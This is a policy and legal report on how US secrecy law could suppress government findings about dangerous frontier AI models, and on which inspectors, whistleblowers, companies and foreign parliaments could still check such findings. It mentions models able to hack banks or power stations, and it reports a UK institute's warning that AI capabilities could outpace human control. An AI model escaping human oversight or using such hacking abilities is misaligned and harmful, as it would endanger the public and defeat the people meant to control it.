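Anyone who receives classified information from the government first signs a nondisclosure agreement, and courts enforce these agreements strictly. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Saigon during the Vietnam War, had promised to let the CIA review anything he wrote about the agency. In 1977 he published a critical book about the American evacuation without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified. The U.S. Supreme Court still made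 him hand over his profits in *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

Snepp argued that the agreement was a prior restraint, a government measure that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The Court rejected this argument 6–3, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States*. The decision is still binding, though an essay in Just Security calls the procedure highly irregular because the Court heard no oral argument and dealt with the First Amendment in a footnote.

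An AI engineer who studies the NSA's benchmark under such an agreement therefore cannot publish it. The same reasoning does not extend to the company's own earlier tests. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the D.C. Circuit wrote that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material, even when the writer is a former CIA officer. A developer could still agree to keep unclassified material confidential in return for government testing, but the confidentiality terms under EO 14409 are unpublished.

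An engineer who learns a fact from the company's own test and then reads it in the NSA's classified results may struggle to prove that a later article draws only on the company's test. Companies can reduce this problem by recording their own findings before any classified briefing.

### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can bind people who never agreed to keep a secret. It applies even to inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). If the head of an interested agency considers publication of an invention detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Patent Office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American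 Scientists, 2016). An order lasts up to a year, but agencies can renew it. Violations carry up to two years in prison.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in that fiscal year, up from 125 the year before. The Navy and Air Force sponsored most of them, and the NSA sponsored two. None was a "John Doe" order, one imposed on a private inventor, compared with 25 the year before. The video *Your patent sucks* gives later, second-hand figures of 6,543 orders in force and 18 John Doe orders in fiscal 2025.

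A secrecy order could stop a company from describing a training method that it had tried to patent. It would not cover a finding that a model can break into a bank's computers, because a test result is not an invention. It also would not cover a method that a developer kept as a trade secret and never tried to patent. The Federation of American Scientists noted after fiscal 2018 that the government had not released its criteria for these orders, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many concern AI.

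### Information that is secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further. Its "Restricted Data" category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted even if no official has marked it and its author never worked for the government. Disclosing it is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it or to help a foreign nation. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

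According to Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, model weights might be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act if they contain nuclear weapons information that the public could extract. If a developer keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers would qualify. They also suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks could help the government show that the developer had reason to expect harm. That would discourage developers from looking for such risks or reporting them.

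The Act does not help officials who want to suppress a finding about hacking. They would probably have to ask a court for an injunction that no statute authorizes.

### The First Amendment test

In June 1971 the New York Times and the Washington Post published material from the Pentagon Papers, and the Nixon administration sued to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" that it is unconstitutional, and that the government had not overcome it.

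The more detailed tests come from separate opinions. Justices Black and Douglas thought courts could never block the publication of news. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". He believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but could not say that disclosing any of them would meet this standard.

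Justice White joined Stewart's opinion and added that no statute authorised the injunction. He left open whether Congress could pass a narrow one. He also warned that newspapers could be prosecuted after publication even if courts refused to block it.

Suppose a developer wants to announce that its unreleased model can break into power station control systems, but not how it does so. To block the announcement, the government would have to show that serious damage was practically certain to follow. Prosecuting the developer would also be difficult. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft, because he had compiled them from information the government had not kept secret.

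### *United States v. The Progressive*

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, using public sources and interviews. The article explained three concepts that a court later listed: separate stages, compression, and radiation coupling. Morland wanted citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe.

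The magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

On 26 March Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of the technical passages. In his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he acknowledged that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed the harm of wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom of speech against the possibility that wrongly allowing publication would contribute to a nuclear war, which no later court could undo.

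Warren distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were about past events, and said the most important difference was the Atomic Energy Act. He also concluded that the harm met Stewart's test, so he could have issued the injunction without the Act. In his view, the public could debate nuclear secrecy without knowing how to build the bomb.

Experts disagreed about whether the information was secret. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, testified for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design. An expert opinion in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of case papers, argued that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the basic idea, which took up only eleven lines of the manuscript, from public sources. Warren considered appointing his own experts but decided they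 would only add more opinions.

The defendants then learned that two government reports on the subject had been available for years in a public section of the Los Alamos Scientific Library. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still kept the injunction in place. Warren held that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this did not put them in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that the order made it hard for him even to explain the case, because he could not discuss the article's specific contents.

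The injunction failed in September, when a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter describing how the bomb worked. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The appeals court never ruled on the injunction, so other courts do not have to follow Warren's decision.

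### How far the comparison with AI holds

The strongest similarity between Morland's article and AI is that combining public facts can create a new danger. Morland combined them through interviews and library research, and an AI model could do it for anyone who asks. Publishing model weights may also be harder to undo than publishing an article, because people can copy and run them without the developer's help. A leak of the weights could be more dangerous than Morland's article was, because running a capable model requires only computers, while building a hydrogen bomb requires an industrial base.

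A capability finding is usually much less dangerous than weapon design data. If a company announces that its model can break into power stations, criminals learn what to look for, but they do not get the model or a working attack. The operators also learn of the danger and can repair their systems. Warren allowed the magazine to criticise nuclear secrecy and blocked only the technical details. A judge who followed his reasoning might block publication of attack code but allow the company to say that its model was dangerous.

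The value of secrecy also depends on how long it delays others. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, so a delay could be very valuable. AI developers may match each other's capabilities within months, which would reduce the benefit of silencing one of them. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix a serious flaw.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models but not the weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, while weights are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine. Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged export licensing for his encryption software. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, which programmers can read, was protected in that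 case, but did not extend the ruling to code that only machines read. The court later withdrew the opinion.

The argument about weights is open to challenge because researchers study them to understand how models work, and the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. But even if weights are speech, courts often let the government regulate what software does. The table gives the likely position for each kind of material.

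| What a developer publishes | Is it protected speech? | Case for blocking publication |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that a model passed a dangerous-capability test | Almost certainly | Weak, unless the statement itself enables an attack |
| Attack code or instructions the model produced | Probably | Stronger, especially before a flaw is repaired |
| A paper on a training method | Probably | Depends on proof that the method would quickly cause severe harm |
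| Model weights | Unsettled | Potentially strong, because others can run the model |

### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher examine a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let agencies classify sensitive AI research even if private researchers produced it. They consider the policy sound but expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint that the government could enforce only with strong evidence. Congress would have to authorise it clearly, because courts now require explicit permission for agency decisions of major economic or political importance.

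In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had demonstrated AI causing destruction on the scale of a nuclear weapon. GAO's covert tests and Anthropic's report on Mythos have since given officials better evidence that models have dangerous abilities, but it still does not show that publishing a particular research paper would cause immediate and irreparable damage.

Article VIII of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would go beyond secrecy by dividing restricted AI research into controlled and banned work. An international secretariat could move the boundary as conditions change. The article cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent and notes that the *Progressive* case ended before the Supreme Court could rule on born-secret information.

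Critics doubt that such restrictions would work. *Restricting Dangerous Research* cites American controls on encryption software, which the government largely abandoned in 2000, as evidence that countries struggle to stop research from spreading. Zhang and Henderson want clear federal thresholds for nuclear risks, but suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should focus on later steps towards a weapon, for example by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. That approach is weaker against cyberattacks, which need no rare material.

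The America First Policy Institute (2026) is more concerned that the government knows too little. It argues that the most capable models are available only to company staff, and that companies should have to disclose models at every stage of development. Without such a duty, a classification law could protect only findings officials already knew about.

### What companies could still tell Congress and the courts

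A confidentiality agreement does not by itself excuse a company from a congressional subpoena, and a judge can order disclosure under protective terms. The agreement would still discourage the company from volunteering information, so a committee would have to know what to ask for. If the documents included the NSA's results, the president could sue to block the subpoena, as Ford did in the AT&T case. Employees may have separate rights under whistleblower law.

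Patent secrecy orders would affect fewer documents, but the Invention Secrecy Act has no express exception for Congress, so a company would probably ask permission before showing a committee a secret application. Courts have more experience with these cases. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court allowed an inventor to seek compensation in a closed trial, even though the government had invoked the state secrets privilege.

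An injunction could be broader, depending on its wording. Warren's temporary order barred the magazine from disclosing the restricted material "in any manner", which appears to include sending it to a senator. A developer under a similar order would have to ask the judge for an exception before briefing a committee.

A law that made AI findings secret from the moment they are created would change the most. The executive could treat a developer's own test results as national security information, which would strengthen a president's claim to keep them from Congress. The executive could also more easily invoke the state secrets privilege against the hospital.

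Congress could avoid some of this by writing its own access into the law. When Congress created the original nuclear secrecy rules in 1946, it also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the civilian agency in charge of the programme had to keep "fully and currently informed". Congress abolished the committee in 1977. An AI law would need a similar provision that also covered companies, because the National Security Act's duty to inform the intelligence committees applies only to the executive branch.

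## Inspectors general, auditors and whistleblowers

A committee can subpoena a secret test report only if it knows the report exists. The people most likely to know are inside the agencies and the AI companies. Some are employed to watch the government, while others come across a problem and have to decide whether to report it.

| Check | Access to secrets | Who receives its reports | Who can stop it |
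|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | All of their agency's records | The agency head and Congress | The agency head, on some secret subjects; the president, by dismissing them |
| Government Accountability Office | Most agency records, but little about intelligence | Congress | The president, who can bar it from suing for intelligence records |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records on counterterrorism, except covert action | The president and Congress | The president and the Senate, by leaving its seats empty |
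| Urgent-concern complaint | Whatever the employee knows | The intelligence committees | An inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence, in practice |

### Inspectors general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general a right to their agency's records, including classified ones. They report to Congress twice a year. If one reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the agency head, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them.

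The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security run the AI testing framework, and each has an inspector general. The NSA has one too, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a group. Even without being able to judge how dangerous a model is, any of these inspectors general could find out whether officials applied the same threshold to every model, how they chose the partners who got early access, and who could copy a developer's weights while the government had them.

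However, the heads of all three departments can block an audit that would involve intelligence or certain other national security secrets. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and must explain any use of it to the intelligence committees within seven days. Congress also receives written notice when a department head blocks an audit, so it would at least know to ask about it.

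No audit of the classified AI tests was public by early December 2026, six months after the order. This is not very surprising, since audits often take a year or more and a finished report could be classified.

### The dismissals of 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. One was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who had held the same job at the NSA. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Trump gave no notice, and the only reason given in the emails was "changing priorities".

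Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Trump had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because she thought it would achieve little, since he could have dismissed them again after sending Congress the required notice. The ruling leaves the notice rule weakly enforced, because a president who ignores it may succeed in removing an official even if a court rules against him eight months later.

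A week after the ruling, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government. Some inspectors general's websites went offline, including pages for reporting misconduct. The Senate has confirmed some replacements, including Christopher Fox, who became inspector general for the intelligence agencies in October 2025. Replacements have the same legal powers as the inspectors general who were dismissed, but they also know about the dismissals.

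### The Government Accountability Office

Only Congress, not the president, can remove the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. But GAO has limited access to intelligence records. It can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, unless they concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, agencies are generally to cooperate with GAO but usually keep it out of core intelligence work such as collection and analysis.

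Congress has not pushed hard against these limits. David Walker, then Comptroller General, told a Senate hearing in 2008 that GAO still had office space at the NSA but did not use it because no one in Congress was asking it to do work there.

GAO needed no agency's permission for its covert tests of four chatbots in spring 2026, because its staff used products that anyone could buy. It could test a model's hacking skills the same way and compare the results with what officials say in public. To review the classified tests themselves, a committee could ask GAO to start with CISA and the Treasury, whose roles in the framework are harder to describe as intelligence work than the NSA's. None of this would help with threat findings, because GAO cannot reproduce intelligence such as an intercepted phone call.

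### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and other rights. It has five seats, at most three of which can go to members of one party, and needs three members to act formally. Its members have security clearances, and its reports have sometimes led to changes in the law, most notably the 2014 report on the collection of Americans' phone records.

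In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democrats, which left one member, the Republican Beth Williams. Two of them, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. The statute gives members six-year terms but does not say whether a president may dismiss them early. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the president may not, reasoning that a board created to give independent advice about the executive could not do its job if the president could fire its members at will. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order, so the two stayed off the board during the appeal.

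Even with all its members, the board could do little about EO 14409, because the board's remit is terrorism and doesn't cover testing whether a model can break into a bank. It would have a better claim to examine the NSA's use of a frontier model to search intercepted messages for terrorists. Losing Felten would matter for that work, because few people who oversee intelligence have his technical training.

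### Reporting an urgent concern

Most federal employees can rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, but Congress excluded the staff of the NSA, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies. They have a separate procedure for taking a complaint to Congress:

1. The employee, or an employee of an agency's contractor, reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or, for complaints to the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, to the Director of National Intelligence.
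3. That official has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee can go to the committees directly. The employee must first give notice and follow the official's directions on how to do so securely.

A complaint about an urgent concern should reach Congress within 21 days. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. A disagreement about public policy does not count. The law bars courts from reviewing how officials handle a complaint, so an employee cannot ask a judge to send a delayed complaint to Congress.

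### The Ukraine complaint

The procedure failed at the third step in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence officer complained that Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The complaint was based partly on a phone call between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found it credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August, the last day allowed.

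Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that he had no duty to forward it. The office reasoned that the complaint was not an urgent concern because a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. About 70 inspectors general later objected in a joint letter, warning that the opinion could discourage people from coming forward.

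Atkinson partly got around the obstacle on 9 September by telling the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing what it said. The House committee's chair, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena four days later, and newspapers then worked out that the complaint concerned Ukraine. The committees received it on 25 September, 44 days after the officer had filed it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

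The legal opinion had some merit, since the statute at the time referred to activities within the Director's responsibility. But it let a subordinate of the president, advised by lawyers who also worked for the president, decide whether Congress should see a complaint about him. Congress has since rewritten the definition to cover intelligence activities of the federal government that are a matter of national security. How that definition applies to AI could still be disputed. If an NSA analyst complained that officials had quietly raised the threshold so that a particular company's model would fall below it, government lawyers could answer that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity, or that where to set a threshold is a policy question.

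Secrecy can also delay a complaint. In May 2025 an intelligence employee complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the complaint had still not reached Congress, partly because of disputes over how to send such a sensitive document. The Gang of Eight got access to it that month. An acting inspector general had not found the allegation against Gabbard credible, and her office denied obstructing the complaint. Even so, an accused official can have a say in how the complaint reaches Congress, and a dispute about safe handling could easily recur with a finding based on the NSA's own hacking tools.

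CISA employees have a different route because CISA is not an intelligence agency. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers their disclosures of classified information to Congress if a non-intelligence agency classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A CISA official could probably give a committee information that CISA had classified, but not the NSA's benchmark.

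### An engineer with a clearance

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a clearance and works with the NSA on its tests. At a classified briefing, she learns that a model her company already sells passed the threshold by a wide margin. Her managers and the agency agree to say nothing. She thinks hospitals and water companies should be warned.

The intelligence whistleblower laws cover employees of contractors as well as officials. They may not cover an employee whose company volunteered its model under EO 14409, because a volunteer is not obviously a contractor. If the company also sells services to the Pentagon, the employee might try the laws that protect the staff of other federal contractors, but those exclude work for intelligence agencies. The US Senate has taken up a bill, S. 874, to protect contractors' employees from reprisals ordered by federal officials. The bill would protect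 this employee from such reprisals only if she counted as a contractor's employee.

Private-sector law has a different gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that AI employees worry about are still legal. For example, it may be legal to sell a model that can break into hospital software. The paper cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

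California's 2025 frontier AI law covers some catastrophic dangers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer's protection could depend on her job description. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

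No state law can permit a whistleblower to reveal a federal secret. If she told a reporter, she could go to prison, however good her reasons. Her safest course is probably to take the finding to the NSA's inspector general through a secure channel, because inspectors general accept complaints from anyone and their staff can read classified material. The inspector general could then inform Congress. That would deal with the secrecy problem, but her employer might still be free to dismiss her.

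Employees who raise safety concerns risk dismissal. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and one of them believed the reason was "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and colleagues who are thinking of speaking up can seldom tell which account of such a dismissal is right.

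### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), they could report two kinds of problem:

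- **A security vulnerability.** This is a lapse that could let someone steal AI technology or let a foreign entity acquire it.
- **An AI violation.** This includes breaking federal law on AI, and also a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

The second category matters most for capability findings, because it would let employees report a danger that no law yet forbids. The first would cover many of the facts behind a threat finding, such as weak protection of a model's weights. Employees would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the securities regulator's programme for people who report fraud.

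The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records that it went to the health, education and labour committee. Grassley chairs a different committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the health committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

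The bill would help the engineer less than it would help most of her colleagues. It covers retaliation by employers, so she would have a claim if the company dismissed her for a lawful report. But it would not permit anyone to disclose a classified finding, and it would not stop the government from withdrawing her clearance, which she needs to do her job. Congress could close this gap by adding cleared employees of AI companies to the urgent-concern procedure, whether or not their employer has a contract, and by stating that the government's model tests count as an intelligence activity for that purpose.

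### Companies and allies as substitute checks

The engineer's employer might also object to what the government is doing. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, argues that scholars have paid too much attention to committees, courts and leakers, which provide only limited checks on secret programmes. She proposes technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies as further checks. The executive needs their help because they know a great deal about the targets of national security operations and sometimes control those targets. Deeks adds that, unlike leakers, they can challenge the executive without revealing its secrets, because they can object in private.

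Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) extends the argument to AI. Outsiders cannot see into secret government programmes, and even experts cannot fully explain how an AI model reaches its answers. When an agency uses such a model in secret, overseers face both problems. An AI company has an advantage over a committee because it understands the model better and may know how the government uses it.

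Yahoo's case shows that a company can play this role. In 2007 it refused a secret order to help the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and fought the order in the secret surveillance court. The government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008 and complied, but because it had refused at first, judges heard an argument against a secret programme that they would not otherwise have heard.

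The main limit on such checks, which the Deeks article recognises, is that they last only while the executive needs the company's cooperation. Frontier AI developers have bargaining power because the government cannot yet build comparable models itself. But the government can usually turn to a competitor, and it can hurt a company that resists. Anthropic refused two military uses of its models and had to go to court over the consequences. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in June, it reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October Anthropic warned prospective investors that it would probably remain subject to disproportionate government scrutiny (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

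Anthropic still sued, which counts in favour of Deeks's argument. A less wealthy company, or one with more government contracts, might have given in. Companies would be harder to punish if they refused together, but doing so carries legal risk. After several AI leaders endorsed a slower pace of development in September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

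Apart from their dependence on the government, companies have incentives that make them a decent check on false alarms but a poor one on suppressed warnings. If the NSA exaggerates the danger of a model, the developer has every reason to object. If the NSA finds a real danger or a theft of the model's weights and keeps quiet, the developer may be relieved, because the news would drive away customers. A rival would gain from publicity but is unlikely to know about the finding.

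States have less at stake commercially and can produce findings that no federal official controls. In September, California set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. But these evaluators and auditors can examine only what companies show them voluntarily or because state law requires it.

Allies can run their own tests too, if they can get the models. In September 2026 the US government reportedly ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing models with the UK's AI Security Institute, then restored its access by mid-October. The Telegraph reported this, citing unnamed sources, and *Early Edition* (2026), a digest by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, relayed it. If the report is right, the US government can stop an ally from testing American models within weeks, at least while the leading developers are American.

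## How other democracies oversee secret findings

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, and it is unclear which part of Parliament can examine its secret work. Other democracies face similar questions because they designed their oversight mainly for intelligence agencies, while civilian offices do much of the AI testing.

| Overseer | Who chooses its members | What the executive can withhold | What it can publish | Does it cover AI tests? |
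|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister nominates; Parliament appoints | Sensitive information, if a minister vetoes disclosure | Reports, after the prime minister's deletions | Tests by the intelligence agencies, but not clearly the AI Security Institute's |
| Canada: committee of parliamentarians | The prime minister, in effect | Cabinet papers, sources' identities, some operational secrets | Reports, after the prime minister's deletions | Any department's tests, if they relate to national security |
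| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | The Bundestag | Information about sources, third parties' private data, core government deliberations, allies' secrets | Assessments of particular events, by a two-thirds vote | Only tests by the intelligence services |
| EU: European Parliament | Voters; Parliament then fills its committees | National governments' security information | Anything not confidential | The European Commission's tests, but not national security agencies' |

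### The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee

The *Justice and Security Act 2013* governs the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose nine members come from both Houses of Parliament and can read classified material. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then appoints its own members. A prime minister can therefore keep a troublesome legislator off the committee, which a US president cannot do. But the members elect their own chair, and in 2020 they rejected Boris Johnson's preferred candidate.

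When the committee asks an agency for information, the agency must either provide it or say that a Secretary of State has decided against disclosure. Officials cannot make that decision. The minister can refuse if the information is "sensitive" and national security requires keeping it from the committee, or if the minister would properly refuse to give it to an ordinary parliamentary committee.

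Sensitive information includes details of sources, methods and particular operations, as well as anything that a foreign government has supplied and does not agree to disclose. Suppose the NSA told GCHQ, its British counterpart, that an American model could break into British banks, but refused to let the committee see the finding. A minister could then veto disclosure on national security grounds, even though the committee is responsible for overseeing GCHQ.

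The Intelligence and Security Committee's rights are narrower for particular operations. It can usually demand information only about finished operations that both it and the prime minister consider of significant national interest. The committee says it has also examined current operations many times, with ministers' agreement. A test of a commercial model may not count as an operation, in which case the limit on operations would not apply.

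The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can remove anything he or she thinks would harm the agencies' work. The published version marks deletions with asterisks. Unlike the US intelligence committees, the ISC cannot ask the legislature to overrule the executive.

The Act also sets no deadline for the prime minister's reply. By convention he has ten days, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) asked him to meet that deadline when it sent him its report on Iran in March 2025. The committee had finished the report in November 2023 but did not publish it until July 2025, partly because an election left the committee without members for more than six months. In 2019 the government held back a report on Russian interference until after an election. The Institute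 for Government, a London think tank, says the government seemingly did this because of the report's conclusions, not because of any secrets in it.

Some reports never become public. The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee began an inquiry into cloud computing in May 2021. The government received the committee's "closed report" in January 2026 and sent a closed response in March (Starmer, 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*). Outsiders cannot tell whether the inquiry improved the agencies' security. An AI inquiry that took almost five years would probably cover models no longer in use.

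### Who oversees the AI Security Institute

Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the science ministry, and the House of Commons science committee was its natural overseer. The Burnham government then broke up the ministry. It moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

The move does not automatically bring the institute under the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). The ISC oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ by statute, and other bodies only if its memorandum of understanding with the prime minister covers them. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists two such bodies in the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, but does not list the institute.

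Britain's oversight of its Investment Security Unit, which advises on the risks of foreign takeovers, is a discouraging precedent. The unit moved from the business ministry into the National Security Secretariat, which Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversaw, but the Commons business committee kept responsibility for overseeing the unit. The ISC complained that the business committee could not routinely handle the classified information this required.

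The committee and the prime minister could add the institute by agreement, without a new law. But the committee reported that successive governments had not updated the memorandum since 2013, even as they gave security work to more departments. The committee was also short of staff. Its allocation fell from about 15 posts to nine in 2024/25, while one of the bodies it oversees more than doubled in size. Ministers have since agreed to an increase. The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, so they would be examining their own employer's AI institute, as they already do with the two security units.

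Ordinary select committees can question the institute in public, but the ISC says these committees lack the secure systems and vetted staff needed for regular access to secrets. It is also unclear which committee should lead. The science committee was still operating in September, and its remit includes the use of scientific evidence across government, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, but a different committee normally scrutinises the Cabinet Office.

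The business committee tried to see the institute for its own inquiry into AI and work. Its chair complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute then offered a date when members would be away. The delay may have been ordinary disorganisation during a government restructuring, but it shows how little an informal request can achieve.

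On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the institute believed AI capabilities could outpace human control, though it was highly uncertain. He asked the institute to publish its letter to him that day, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Parliament learned of the warning within a day of the letter's date only because Burnham chose to share it.

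The institute can also test only what developers and the US government allow. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute gets access through voluntary agreements, and that it said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Even if Parliament gave the ISC all of the institute's files, it could still learn nothing about that model.

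### Canada's cleared parliamentarians

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians has up to 11 members from both chambers. The government appoints them on the recommendation of the prime minister, who first consults party leaders and also chooses the chair. A 2017 law calls it a committee "of parliamentarians" because it is not a committee of Parliament and does not have Parliament's power to compel evidence.

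The committee's remit suits AI better than that of its British counterpart. It can review national security work in any department, so it could review tests of a model by either a spy agency or a civilian institute. A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation if it would harm national security. Ministers can also refuse to hand over certain operational secrets, but must give reasons. As in Britain, the prime minister can order deletions before the committee's reports reach Parliament.

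Members of the Canadian committee need a Top Secret clearance, must keep what they learn secret for life, and give up parliamentary immunity for disclosures. A US senator who read an NSA finding aloud in the Senate could not be prosecuted, but a committee member who did the same in Canada's Parliament could go to prison. Ryan Alford, a law professor, argued that Parliament could not remove that immunity by ordinary legislation. He won in 2022, lost on appeal in 2024 and took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada.

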